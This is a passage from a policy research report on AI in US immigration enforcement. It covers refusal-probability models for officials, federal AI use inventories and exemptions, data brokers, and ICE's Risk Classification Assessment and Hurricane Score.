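O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the officials whom AI might replace. Civil servants have several reasons to refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them from punishment for refusing, a later administration might prosecute them for complying, and many have moral or political objections. AI agents would have none of these reasons unless the law required their designers to build in some equivalent. An agency that replaced its staff with AI agents would therefore meet less resistance.

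A similar argument is that AI could reduce leaks. The public learned about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. Agencies would build their AI systems to keep secrets, and officials might come to prefer these systems to human staff for the most controversial work.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of people could matter. Suppose that an unlawful order has to pass through n officials and that each has a probability p of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is

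(1 − p)ⁿ

With ten officials and a 10 percent chance each, this is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If software replaces eight of them, the figure rises to 81 percent.

The result depends heavily on assuming independence and on the 10 percent figure, which is only an illustration. The table gives the chance that nobody objects under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Ten officials | Two officials |
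|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance of objecting, independently | 35% | 81% |
| Each has a 5% chance, independently | 60% | 90% |
| Each has a 1% chance, independently | 90% | 98% |
| Nobody objects to half of the orders; each has a 20% chance of objecting to the others | 55% | 82% |
| All make the same choice and object to 10% of orders | 90% | 90% |

Officials in one agency are unlikely to decide independently whether to carry out an order. They have had the same training, read the same legal memo and answer to the same superiors, who can give a doubtful order to the people least likely to question it. One official's refusal can also encourage others to refuse. When officials think alike, most of them add little protection against such an order, so replacing them with AI would lose little of it. Ten copies of one AI model would be far less independent of one another than the officials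 are. LawAI, a research institute, argues that one wicked official can do only limited damage, but a single AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies.

Immigration officers may also object less often than the example assumes. Knowles and Heeren describe "zealous administration" in the immigration enforcement bureaucracy and attribute it to structural causes deeper than President Trump's agenda. In *Immigration Law's Foot Soldiers*, a review of Irene Vega's study of immigration agents, Lee (2026) finds that agents justify morally ambiguous duties in various ways. Neither work measures how often officers refuse unlawful orders, but if they do so closer to 1 percent of the time than 10 percent, automation would remove a check that was already very weak.

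The government can also weaken the check without AI. Caputo notes that a February 2026 rule created a class of career officials whom the president can dismiss at will, with no right of appeal, and that a June order put the rule into effect. If fear of dismissal halved the chance that each official would object to an order, the chance that none of the ten objected would rise from 35 to 60 percent, even if all ten kept their jobs.

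O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with future agents that could do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. They acknowledge that the most advanced AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. The tools that immigration agencies have described still leave people to make the arrests, but they can change how much those people know. If an app sends an officer to an address, the officer may not know why the app ranked it highly, and so may have no reason to suspect that the choice was unlawful. In the formula, existing tools are more likely to reduce p than n.

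Chinmayi Sharma, Adler's co-author, told Hendrix that the public had learned almost all of the most frightening facts about current immigration enforcement from leaks and whistleblowers. She expects automation to remove such people from the process, but the leaks she cites show that it has not done so yet. New systems also add potential witnesses, including the engineers who build them.

### Speed and hidden responsibility

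O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems could act too fast for the courts, and could act online without anyone being able to tell that the government was responsible. Both arguments are strongest for future agents that act by themselves. In deportation today, most of the speed comes from expedited removal, and software mainly shortens the search beforehand.

Hidden responsibility is already a practical concern in less dramatic cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns of an AI agent that unlawfully raises a debt or refuses a benefit when nobody can show that any officer made the decision. A claimant may then struggle to find out whom to challenge and on what grounds. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that responsibility disappears because of how people design the technology and the institution around it,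 not because AI makes this inevitable. If they are right, an agency that cannot name a responsible official has made a choice, and its leaders can be held to account for it.

Mackler's best evidence that immigration enforcement already shows such problems is that applicants may not learn why they are under suspicion. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides many asylum claims, uses a text analysis tool to flag applications for extra scrutiny. It does not tell applicants about the flag, and its officers need special permission to raise the tool's findings in an interview. An applicant can see which officer is responsible for the decision but may never get to answer the suspicion behind it.

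Mackler's evidence about scale is harder to interpret. ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to look for deportation leads on social media and bought access to a platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day. Mackler points out that 30 people cannot review that many posts, but they would only need to review the ones the software selected. They could catch an innocent post that it flagged, but they would have no practical way to check how it selected posts.

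ICE's Hurricane Score shows how software can seem to confirm its own results. According to Mackler, the score factored in how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Closer monitoring could therefore raise the score, and the higher score could justify even closer monitoring.

These examples support part of the theory by showing agencies acting on reasons that the people affected cannot see, which makes the decisions harder to contest. Mackler does not identify an unlawful order that was carried out because software had replaced a reluctant official, or a case in which a tool acted too fast for a court that would otherwise have stopped it. Those parts of the theory remain predictions.

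### Buying what cities refuse to give

The federal government has never had enough officers or information to enforce immigration law alone, so it has relied on states and cities. The Constitution does not allow it to force them to help, and "sanctuary" cities refuse to. In *Immigration Enforcement and Constraints on Information Commandeering*, Sharma and Adler treat these refusals as a practical limit on federal power, because the federal government then has to bear the costs of its own policy.

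Sharma and Adler argue that private companies are removing this limit. If a city will not share information about its residents, ICE can buy similar information from a data broker. Federal officers can also get data from license plate cameras that a city installed for its own police. Sharma and Adler call this problem the "leaky sanctuary". Platforms such as ImmigrationOS then combine the data. Because federal contracts require suppliers to use compatible formats, a company that withdrew on principle would be easy to replace. Palantir may be an exception because it runs the central platform.

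This theory depends less on future technology than the others do. AI makes the purchased records quicker to use, but the theory would hold to some extent even if ICE clerks searched them by hand, because buying data lets the agency get it without the city's cooperation.

The theory explains the supply of information better than the supply of manpower. A data broker can sell ICE an address, but it cannot hold a suspect in the county jail until officers arrive. When a city refuses to hold suspects, ICE has to find and arrest them itself, so the refusal still makes its work harder. ICE can also get around a city's policy without vendors. Sharma notes that some local police pass information to ICE in defiance of their own city's rules.

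Cities can also respond. Adler describes councils trying to pause or cancel their contracts with Flock, a supplier of license plate cameras. The results have been mixed. Sharma reports that the council in Troy, New York, declined to renew its contract, and that the mayor then declared an emergency to keep the cameras running. The outcomes of these disputes matter well beyond the cities themselves if Chacón is right, in *Immigration Federalism*, that state power may be the only significant means left of rebalancing immigration law.

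### The case for executive control

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why any of this would necessarily be bad, since voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. A commentary in Fortune (2025) makes the same case more enthusiastically, arguing that AI allows power to return from the bureaucracy to elected officials.

The refusal calculation supports this objection as much as it supports the worry about unlawful orders. Suppose that ten officials dislike a lawful policy and each has a 10 percent chance of obstructing it. The policy would go unobstructed only 35 percent of the time, and the people who voted for it would have good reason to complain. Anyone who argues for keeping friction has to explain why stopping unlawful orders is worth delaying lawful ones.

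Rozenshtein answers that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may express what the public wants better than one election does. He also suggests imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. This is largely a disagreement about democracy, and evidence about software will not settle it. But the democratic argument for presidential control covers only lawful orders, and it is a poor defense of secret tools because voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about.

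*The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024) makes a different case, based on how badly human discretion can work. Some judges who hear disability claims for the Social Security Administration have granted benefits 10 percent of the time, and others 90 percent. The agency developed software that reads draft decisions and catches errors. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every office, but the agency can also correct it everywhere at once. This is a benign use of the kind of control in Rozenshtein's adjustable asylum score, but the control that removes differences between officials also lets a president move all of them in one direction.

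Engstrom gives an example of careful design from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county withholds the score from the caseworkers who visit the family, so that a high number does not influence what they find. Mackler describes ICE's Hurricane Score as self-confirming. The comparison suggests that an agency can avoid this problem if it wants to.

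Software can also leave better evidence than an officer's hunch. Logs can record what data a program used, what it recommended and who overrode it. Caputo expects that courts and Congress could use AI to search these records and test an agency's reasoning at much lower cost than today. But the executive keeps the logs, and Sharma warns that vendors can resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets. Better records are therefore most useful at the decision stage, where a judge is more likely to demand them, and least useful for checking how an agency chooses its targets.

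Engstrom warns that heavy legal requirements can paralyze a government that "already lacks vigor", and that wealthy parties exploit new procedures more readily than poor ones. Requirements that applied only to algorithms could lead an agency to return to unrecorded human judgment, which would receive less scrutiny. He also suspects that much of the harm from automation comes from small, underfunded agencies that cannot supervise crude software. An agency that loses control of its own program can ruin people's lives without making its political leaders any stronger, so not every benefits scandal is evidence of growing executive power. The concern about vigor is less persuasive for immigration enforcement, if Knowles and Heeren are right that such enforcement is zealous.

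Not all the power that frontline staff lose will necessarily reach the president. Engstrom expects AI to move discretion "up, over, and out" to managers, technical staff and private contractors respectively. Frontline workers also resist by working slowly or entering misleading data. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* raises the fear that automation will leave the president with a bureaucracy he cannot dismiss, which is the opposite of Rozenshtein's fear.

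## Counts of government AI use, from 2020 to 2026

If the timing claim is right, immigration and border agencies should have had more AI, and had it sooner, than agencies of similar size whose decisions courts examine closely. The available counts support this only in part, and some are evidence against it.

### The 2020 canvass

Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Government by Algorithm*, made the first systematic count of federal AI use for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. Between January and August 2019, they searched websites, press releases, congressional testimony and similar sources for machine learning tools that the 142 largest agencies outside the military and intelligence services were planning, testing or using. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies, about a third of them fully deployed.

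Law enforcement was the leading policy area, followed by health and financial regulation, but the counts by agency weaken this as evidence for the timing claim. The Office of Justice Programs, which awards grants and funds crime research, accounted for 12 of the Justice Department's 16 uses. The Securities and Exchange Commission had 10 and the Social Security Administration had 7. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which screens people and goods entering the country, had 4, and ICE had 3 at most.

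CBP and Social Security each employed roughly 60,000 people at the time, so Social Security had more AI uses per employee than CBP, as well as more in total. The Securities and Exchange Commission, with fewer than 5,000 employees, had far more per employee than either.

But the canvass is weak evidence against the timing claim, because it could find only what agencies had made public. A securities regulator may want traders to know that it monitors them with software, while ICE had less reason to publicize its tools. ICE first used its Hurricane Score in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), when the researchers were conducting their search.

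### The federal inventory and its growth

Agencies have had to publish lists of their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, of which about 200 were in use. It found gaps or errors in 15 of 20 lists. The next year's consolidated list had 710 entries. It is more likely that agencies were still working out what to count than that they dropped some 500 tools in a year.

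The federal inventory of AI uses for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports growth of 105 percent since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70 percent. Both are correct, but they use different totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on December 17, 2024. After more submissions, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by January 23, 2025. The later total is the better base because it is more complete, and it makes the increase 69 percent.

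Even that figure overstates adoption. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that it had started reporting research and development uses it previously left out. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase, and without it the growth rate falls to about 51 percent.

The table compares OMB's revised 2024 figures with 2025 figures from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tallies OMB's latest file.

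| Agency | Uses, 2024 | Uses, 2025 | Change | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | +65% | 2 |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | +2,261% | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | +60% | 215 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | +330% | 29 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | +31% | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 238 | +30% | 55 |
| Social Security | 23 | 33 | +43% | 9 |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 | +69% | 445 |

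Homeland Security's count of AI uses grew more slowly than the government-wide count, and at almost the same rate as the Justice Department's. Counts are only one measure, but if limited court review strongly encouraged AI use, one would expect faster growth at the department that contains both ICE and CBP.

These counts are a crude measure of AI use, because one entry may be a face recognition app that thousands of officers carry and another may be a prototype on one analyst's laptop. By AI Analytics' count, agencies had fully deployed only 1,040 of the 3,611 uses, and 1,479 had not reached the pilot stage. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also let agencies report 20 common tasks, such as summarizing a long document with a commercial product, once for the whole agency, so giving every employee a chatbot may add nothing to the total.

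### Criminal, immigration and benefits uses

Counts by function come closer to testing the claim. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists 170 AI uses that support law enforcement at the Justice Department and 86 at Homeland Security. Social Security has 17 for service delivery and benefits processing. Within Homeland Security, CBP reported 49 of the law enforcement uses and ICE reported 29, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

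The Justice Department has about twice as many law enforcement uses of AI as Homeland Security, although courts review criminal enforcement much more closely than immigration enforcement. Staff size does not explain the difference, because Justice has perhaps a third more staff than CBP and ICE had together before ICE's recent hiring, but more than twice as many law enforcement uses as the two agencies combined.

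Close court review evidently does not keep AI out of an enforcement agency, though it may influence where the agency uses it. Some of the Justice Department's tools, such as the FBI threat-sorting software that Brookings mentions, work at the selection stage, where courts see little even in criminal cases. The Justice figure therefore counts against the claim that AI goes first to immigration. The inventory cannot show whether AI goes first to selection, because it does not record the stage at which a tool operates.

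Not all of the 86 Homeland Security uses are about immigration. According to Nextgov, the department uses some of its face recognition for child endangerment and national security investigations. Excluding such uses would widen the gap between criminal and immigration enforcement.

The comparison between benefits and the border, where courts review least, supports the timing claim better, though only in part. The 2020 canvass found 4 uses at CBP and 7 at Social Security, while the 2025 list has 83 uses of all kinds at CBP and 33 at Social Security. If both counts are roughly right, the border agency started behind and then overtook Social Security, which would fit "more densely" but not "earlier".

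But the federal list is a particularly bad guide to AI in benefits. It omits any system that runs on fixed rules, as well as the software of the state agencies that run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food assistance from day to day. Some federal work on fraud also takes place outside Social Security. Engstrom and colleagues found that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, part of Health and Human Services, was developing tools to predict health care fraud. Counting only Social Security's 17 uses would miss most of the programs in which officials look for fraud.

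### ICE's growth and the new money

FedScoop found that ICE added 25 uses between the July 2025 and January 2026 versions of the Homeland Security list, nearly doubling its total to 51. The department's active uses rose by about 37 percent over the same period, and ICE accounted for a little under half of that increase. Uses outside ICE grew by roughly a quarter.

ICE's budget and workforce grew over the same period. On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over roughly four years, on top of its regular budget of around $10 billion a year. In January 2026 DHS announced that ICE had more than doubled its officers and agents, from 10,000 to 22,000. AI uses grew by a similar proportion, so the number of uses per officer hardly changed. One would expect this if money or political priority were driving the purchases and AI were simply growing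 along with everything else.

The budget law cannot explain everything on the new list, because ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app, in May 2025, before the law passed. The administration's wish for more deportations could explain that purchase without any new appropriation. So could the decline in court review, because the government was extending expedited removal nationwide that year. The three explanations overlap almost completely in time, so we cannot separate them by comparing two versions of the list from six months apart.

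Comparing CBP with ICE could help show how much of the rise in ICE's use of AI came from new money and how much from the loss of court review inside the country. The law that funded ICE also gave CBP a large sum, but officers at the border needed no suspicion for a routine search either before 2025 or after. If CBP's use of AI rose as fast as ICE's once both had the money, the loss of court review would add little to the explanation. A count of CBP's deployed tools at several dates before and after July 2025 would be more useful here than another total for the whole department.

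It is also unclear whether ICE's use of AI nearly doubled. By Mackler's figures, ICE had roughly 42 tools in May 2024, rather than the 23 on the public list, and a rise from 42 to 51 is about 21 percent over 20 months. The internal records and the public list may define a tool differently, so the 21 percent figure isn't reliable either. But much of the apparent surge in 2025 could be ICE disclosing software it already had.

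### Who decides what is high-impact

A count of all AI uses gives a translation aid and a deportation risk score equal weight. The count of high-impact uses is narrower, but it reflects how each department reads the definition more than where AI can do the most harm. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 48 percent, many of them in its hospitals. Health and Human Services has 2, although its list of AI uses is the longest in the government.

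In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) traced entries from one year's list to the next and found some apparent inconsistencies. PATTERN, a tool that estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 list. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. Veterans Affairs labeled two ultrasound systems differently even though it reported the same output for both.

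OMB's rules presume that certain AI uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement and biometrics, but agencies can exempt them. The consolidated list shows 110 exemptions. FedScoop counted 46 in the January 2026 Homeland Security list, including ICE's map application, ELITE. Homeland Security has about 7 percent of all federal AI uses but about 42 percent of the exemptions.

The 42 percent is approximate because the 46 are active uses in a January list, while the 110 come from a file that OMB last updated in April and that also covers planned and retired uses. Agencies revised their entries in between and have continued to do so. FedScoop reported that in July 2026 Homeland Security moved at least two more uses from high-impact to exempt, and gave no reason for moving one of them, a CBP identity app for travelers.

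Comparing 42 percent with 7 percent is also a little unfair to Homeland Security, because much of its software falls under the presumption, while most of NASA's was never likely to. A fairer measure is how often a department uses the exemption when it could apply. The number of possible cases is unknown, but adding the exempted uses to the high-impact ones gives a rough estimate.

| Department | Exempted | High-impact | Exempted, as a share of both |
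|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security (active uses) | 46 | 51 | 47% |
| Justice | 32 | 114 | 22% |
| All others | 32 | 276 | 10% |

Homeland Security still stands out, but by a smaller margin. It exempted nearly half of these uses, compared with about a fifth at Justice, whose enforcement work is the most similar.

Some of the exemptions may be right, since a tool that only tidies up addresses is not obviously the main basis for an arrest. But the written reasons give an outsider little to judge by. Das and colleagues found that all 32 Justice entries used the same sentence, which essentially repeats the definition. They also followed 272 uses that agencies had labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of these had dropped out of the top category. Sixteen became exemptions, which require a reason. The other 28 became ordinary uses, which don't require one, and 18 of those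 entries gave none.

The "principal basis" wording favors tools used at the selection stage, because an agency can nearly always say that an officer made the decision later, using other information as well. Das and colleagues found that agencies applied the high-impact label to just under half of the tools that score, rank or flag cases. The exemption figures are therefore more relevant to the consequence claim than to the timing claim. Courts seldom examine immigration agencies' choice of targets, and the agencies can also exempt their targeting software from the executive branch's own safeguards.

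### What the lists leave out

The largest gap in the counts is national security. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies list no individual uses, and other departments leave out AI that is part of a national security system.

The counts also omit AI that DOGE deployed, according to Brookings. This matters because DOGE's stated aims included finding fraud in federal programs, one of the functions this report covers.

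Agencies may also keep a use off the public list if disclosure would conflict with the law, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, some of which protect law enforcement records. OMB forbids them to do this just to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics found 24 entries whose details agencies had withheld, 15 of them from NASA and none from Justice or Homeland Security. This doesn't show that those two departments withheld nothing, because an agency can remove an entire entry without leaving a trace.

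Other omissions look more like carelessness or confusion. Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had initially failed to report 66 uses of AI, including ICE's face recognition, according to Nextgov. Advocacy groups obtained records in court that listed about 75 systems at CBP, 62 of them active. Mackler notes that CBP's public page has since listed about 60, close to the number of active systems.

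Most of these gaps hide AI in areas with little court review, which biases the inventory against the timing claim. The inventory also leaves out state agencies and fixed rules, which hides tools in benefits programs and biases it in the other direction. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so a modest difference between two functions in the federal inventory is weak evidence.

### The test nobody has run

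Yearly totals cannot be used to test the timing claim, which is about which functions got AI first. To test it properly, researchers would first rank functions by strength of court review, then compare when agencies first deployed each kind of tool across those functions. They would have to compare one technique at a time, because language models became useful to most agencies only after 2022. An agency that adopted a language model in 2024 was therefore early, while one that first tried a simple risk score that year was late.

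Statisticians have a standard way to set up such a comparison. For a function that does not yet have the technique, let h(t) be the chance that it adopts it in year t. Then

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βT + γX)

where h₀(t) is the general rate of adoption that year, T is how thin court review is, and X stands for the rival explanations, such as caseload and budget. The timing claim predicts that β is positive when X is left out. The causal claim predicts that β stays positive when X is included. With perhaps 20 functions to compare, the estimate would be imprecise.

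The inventory has become less suitable as a source of dates. The 2024 form had separate fields for when an agency started a project, began to develop or buy the tool, put it into use and retired it. The 2025 form has only one, for when the tool became operational or its pilot began. Agencies do not always fill it in on time. FedScoop found that ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the January 2026 list gave no start date and described the tool as not yet deployed.

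Researchers also cannot easily follow a tool from year to year. OMB's consolidated file for 2024 had no identification numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked them. Das and colleagues had to match entries by name and description, and they could follow only 150 uses through all three lists from 2023 to 2025. An agency must report a retired tool for one year and may then drop it. ICE retired Hurricane Score in 2026, so its entry, which gives one of the earliest dates for predictive AI in immigration enforcement, could soon disappear from the current list.

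Whether AI was used first in benefits or in immigration and border enforcement depends on what counts as AI. By 2008, Social Security was using a statistical model nationwide to pick out likely disability awards, more than a decade before ICE introduced Hurricane Score. But CBP's targeting software goes back to the 1990s, so the border came first if that software's early rules count as AI.

Other countries' lists will not fill the gap soon. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das and Ahmed, 2026) found that 86 percent of the register's 409 systems were for internal efficiency. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that registers rarely include fields for appeals or a system's legal basis. Ranking foreign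 systems by strength of review would require researching the law for each one. For now, contracts, privacy assessments and court files are better sources of dates than any official count, though they cover far fewer tools.

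## Documented systems in immigration arrest and detention

Researchers know more about ICE's Risk Classification Assessment than about any other software in US immigration enforcement, because the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued for records of what the tool recommended and what officers then did. ICE uses the tool after an arrest, when the agency generally has 48 hours to decide whether to hold the person or release them while the removal case continues.

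An officer first answers dozens of questions about the person, which can take half an hour or more, according to an opinion in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Robert Koulish, who studies the tool, told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2022) that the inputs include age, sex, country of birth, immigration and criminal history, and the charges in the removal case. The tool rates the person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It then makes a recommendation, which officers and their supervisors can accept or override.

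ICE introduced the tool nationally in 2013 with four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain unless the person pays a bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. It later removed the bond and release recommendations, so the tool can now only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), an analysis of 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office, found that the tool last recommended bond there on February 13, 2015 and release on June 5, 2017. An ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the release recommendation.

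At this point, ICE gives the person arrested a form with its decision but no hearing, no access to the evidence and no lawyer, according to NYCLU's *Class Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus and Class Complaint* (2020). The person can then ask an immigration judge to reconsider the decision from scratch. In New York, people typically waited several weeks to nearly three months for a first hearing, and judges granted bond to about 40 percent of those who had a bond hearing.

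### Detention rates in New York

NYCLU's complaint began the class action Velesaca v. Decker, and Hausman's figures were its main evidence. In the table, "low-risk" means the tool rated someone a low risk for both flight and danger.

| Year | All decisions | Detained without bond | Low-risk people | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from January 7) | 5,159 | 60% | 151 | 44% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 60% | 331 | 35% |
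| 2015 (bond recommendation removed) | 1,926 | 92% | 124 | 76% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 94% | 113 | 58% |
| 2017 (release recommendation removed) | 2,969 | 97% | 244 | 85% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 99% | 163 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September 30) | 1,647 | 98% | 70 | 96% |

The plaintiffs publicized a real drop in releases of low-risk people. ICE released or offered bond to 47 percent of them (409 of 874) up to June 5, 2017, and to just under 4 percent (12 of 322) after that date. Before the change, ICE detained 53 percent of low-risk people, a figure that The Intercept (2020) misreported as the share the tool had recommended detaining. The tool had recommended release for 69 percent of them, so officers were already stricter than the software.

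The 2017 edit cannot explain most of the decline in releases, because the largest drop came two years earlier. Removing the bond recommendation in February 2015 probably contributed, since the tool had recommended bond in about a fifth of cases until then. But it had never recommended bond for low-risk people, and their detention rate also more than doubled that year. The office was also deciding half as many cases after the Obama administration told ICE to focus on people with serious convictions, so the people it arrested in 2015 may not be comparable to those it arrested in 2014.

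The software also did not dictate what happened to low-risk people after June 2017. In 2018 and 2019, it recommended detention for 27 of 233 low-risk people and referred the other 206 to a supervisor. ICE detained 225 of the 233, so most of the detention decisions were made by supervisors who, at least on paper, could have chosen release.

### What the 2017 edit did

A later study, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025), isolates the software's effect better than the New York totals can by comparing ICE's decisions shortly before and after the edit. The kinds of people ICE arrests and its officers' attitudes usually change gradually, so a sudden change in decisions on the date of an edit probably comes from the edit. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

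On the same day, ICE also changed the tool to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman found that officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and that supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did.

This is direct evidence that headquarters can change thousands of decisions by editing software. A fall of five percentage points means about 5,000 more detentions for every 100,000 decisions. According to HSToday, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Congress had not changed the law in 2017, and ICE did not need to persuade each officer to be stricter.

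If headquarters also gave officers a new instruction on June 5, Hausman's comparison could not separate its effect from that of the software. Managers can also change behavior without software, and Hausman cites research showing that New York police made fewer street stops after their department required more paperwork for each one. The ICE edit differs because people outside the agency could see so little of it. A new memo might have leaked, or a court might have treated it as a rule, but a missing option on a screen looks like a technical detail.

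The edit also pushed officers in a direction they already favored. Before June 2017, they had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Judges in one study of criminal bail did roughly the reverse, rejecting 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because they lack judges' independence. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why they so often overrode recommendations to release. If a president wanted more releases, editing the same software might have much less effect. The case is therefore good evidence for Rozenshtein's theory that software could spread a president's preferences through the bureaucracy, but only for a preference that many officers shared.

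ICE may also have edited the tool to suit its officers. According to Vice, officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the tool's recommendations in the first year, and changes in 2014 reduced the override rate to 7.6 percent. Officers may have found the revised tool more convincing, or ICE may have made it recommend what they were going to do anyway. The department's inspector general still concluded that the tool was "not effective in determining which aliens to release" (DHS OIG 2015). Evans and Koulish, who traced the tool's many versions, argue that it gave "a veneer of risk to a tool of punishment".

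### The lawsuit over the New York policy

In Velesaca v. Decker, ICE denied detaining everyone and did not argue that it could lawfully do so. A deputy director of the New York office swore that officers considered each person individually, and pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in fiscal year 2019 had criminal convictions or pending charges.

The judge was not persuaded, because ICE had not shown that this proportion had risen around 2017. Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, found that the agency could not "credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He did not decide exactly when the change had happened or how much of it the software had caused. On March 31, 2020, the court ordered the office to stop applying standards stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017, but the order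 did not mention the software.

Federal law bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgment about whether to detain a particular person. The plaintiffs avoided this bar by challenging a general policy. They could prove that policy only because ICE's system had recorded every recommendation and every final decision. But NYCLU had to sue for those records, and the order came almost three years after the edit.

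The plaintiffs might not win the same order today. Hellerstein held that the ban on class-wide injunctions did not apply to an order that only told ICE to follow the law. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Aleman Gonzalez* in June 2022. The parties had settled three months earlier, with ICE agreeing to give everyone it arrested in New York an individual assessment, as The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* explains.

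In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that ICE had broken the agreement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they said the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent. President Biden was in office for almost all of that period, so a change of president did not by itself end the practice.

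### Hurricane Score

ICE used Hurricane Score on people it had decided not to detain. In late 2024, nearly 200,000 people were living at home under ICE's Alternatives to Detention program while their cases continued, and ICE tracked them through a phone app or GPS device. Officers reviewed each case from time to time to decide whether to tighten or relax supervision.

For these reviews, an officer or analyst entered information about the person, and a statistical model returned a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a higher estimated risk of absconding. ICE built the model itself and trained it on closed cases from the program, according to *Hurricane Score*, DHS's official inventory entry, which lists age and sex among the variables. In a letter, the department's chief AI officer listed other factors, including violations, time in the program and whether the person had a travel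 document. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) quotes the letter as saying that the score only helped "to inform human decision-making". People could not appeal their scores. In the inventory, DHS attributes this to "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" without specifying which.

A simple model shows how strongly the score could have confirmed itself, as Mackler warns. Let r₀ be the risk estimate based on everything except monitoring, m the level of monitoring, and b the amount that each unit of monitoring adds to the estimate. Then

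r = r₀ + bm

If officers set monitoring in proportion to the estimate, so that m = kr, and bk is less than 1, repeated reviews settle at

r = r₀ / (1 − bk)

With bk at 0.2, the estimate ends up 25 percent too high. With bk at 0.5, it ends up twice as high as it should be, although the person has done nothing different. If bk reached 1, the estimate would keep rising until the score hit its maximum of 5.

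The real value of b is not public, and officers also considered other information, so nobody outside ICE can say how strong this effect was. The monitoring level may also have contained useful information, if officers had chosen closer supervision for people they had good reason to doubt. But the score could reinforce itself in a second way, even if Mackler's account of the inputs is wrong, because closer monitoring catches more violations and the department's own letter lists violations as a factor.

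Closer supervision could also make someone easier to arrest. Parvini and colleagues report that in 2018, employees of the company that runs the program gave GPS locations to federal authorities, who arrested more than 40 people.

ICE retired the score in 2026, after seven years. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that it probably hadn't helped officers as ICE had intended. The inventory lists the score as having passed its required tests, so missing the White House deadline for high-impact AI doesn't obviously explain the retirement.

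### ImmigrationOS and ELITE

Official sources reveal much less about how ICE uses software to find people. In April 2025 Palantir won a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The platform extends a case management system that Palantir already ran for ICE. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues list its publicly described functions as choosing and ranking targets, tracking people who leave the country voluntarily, and managing case logistics through to removal. They could not establish whether ELITE, the map application, is part of ImmigrationOS or a separate product.

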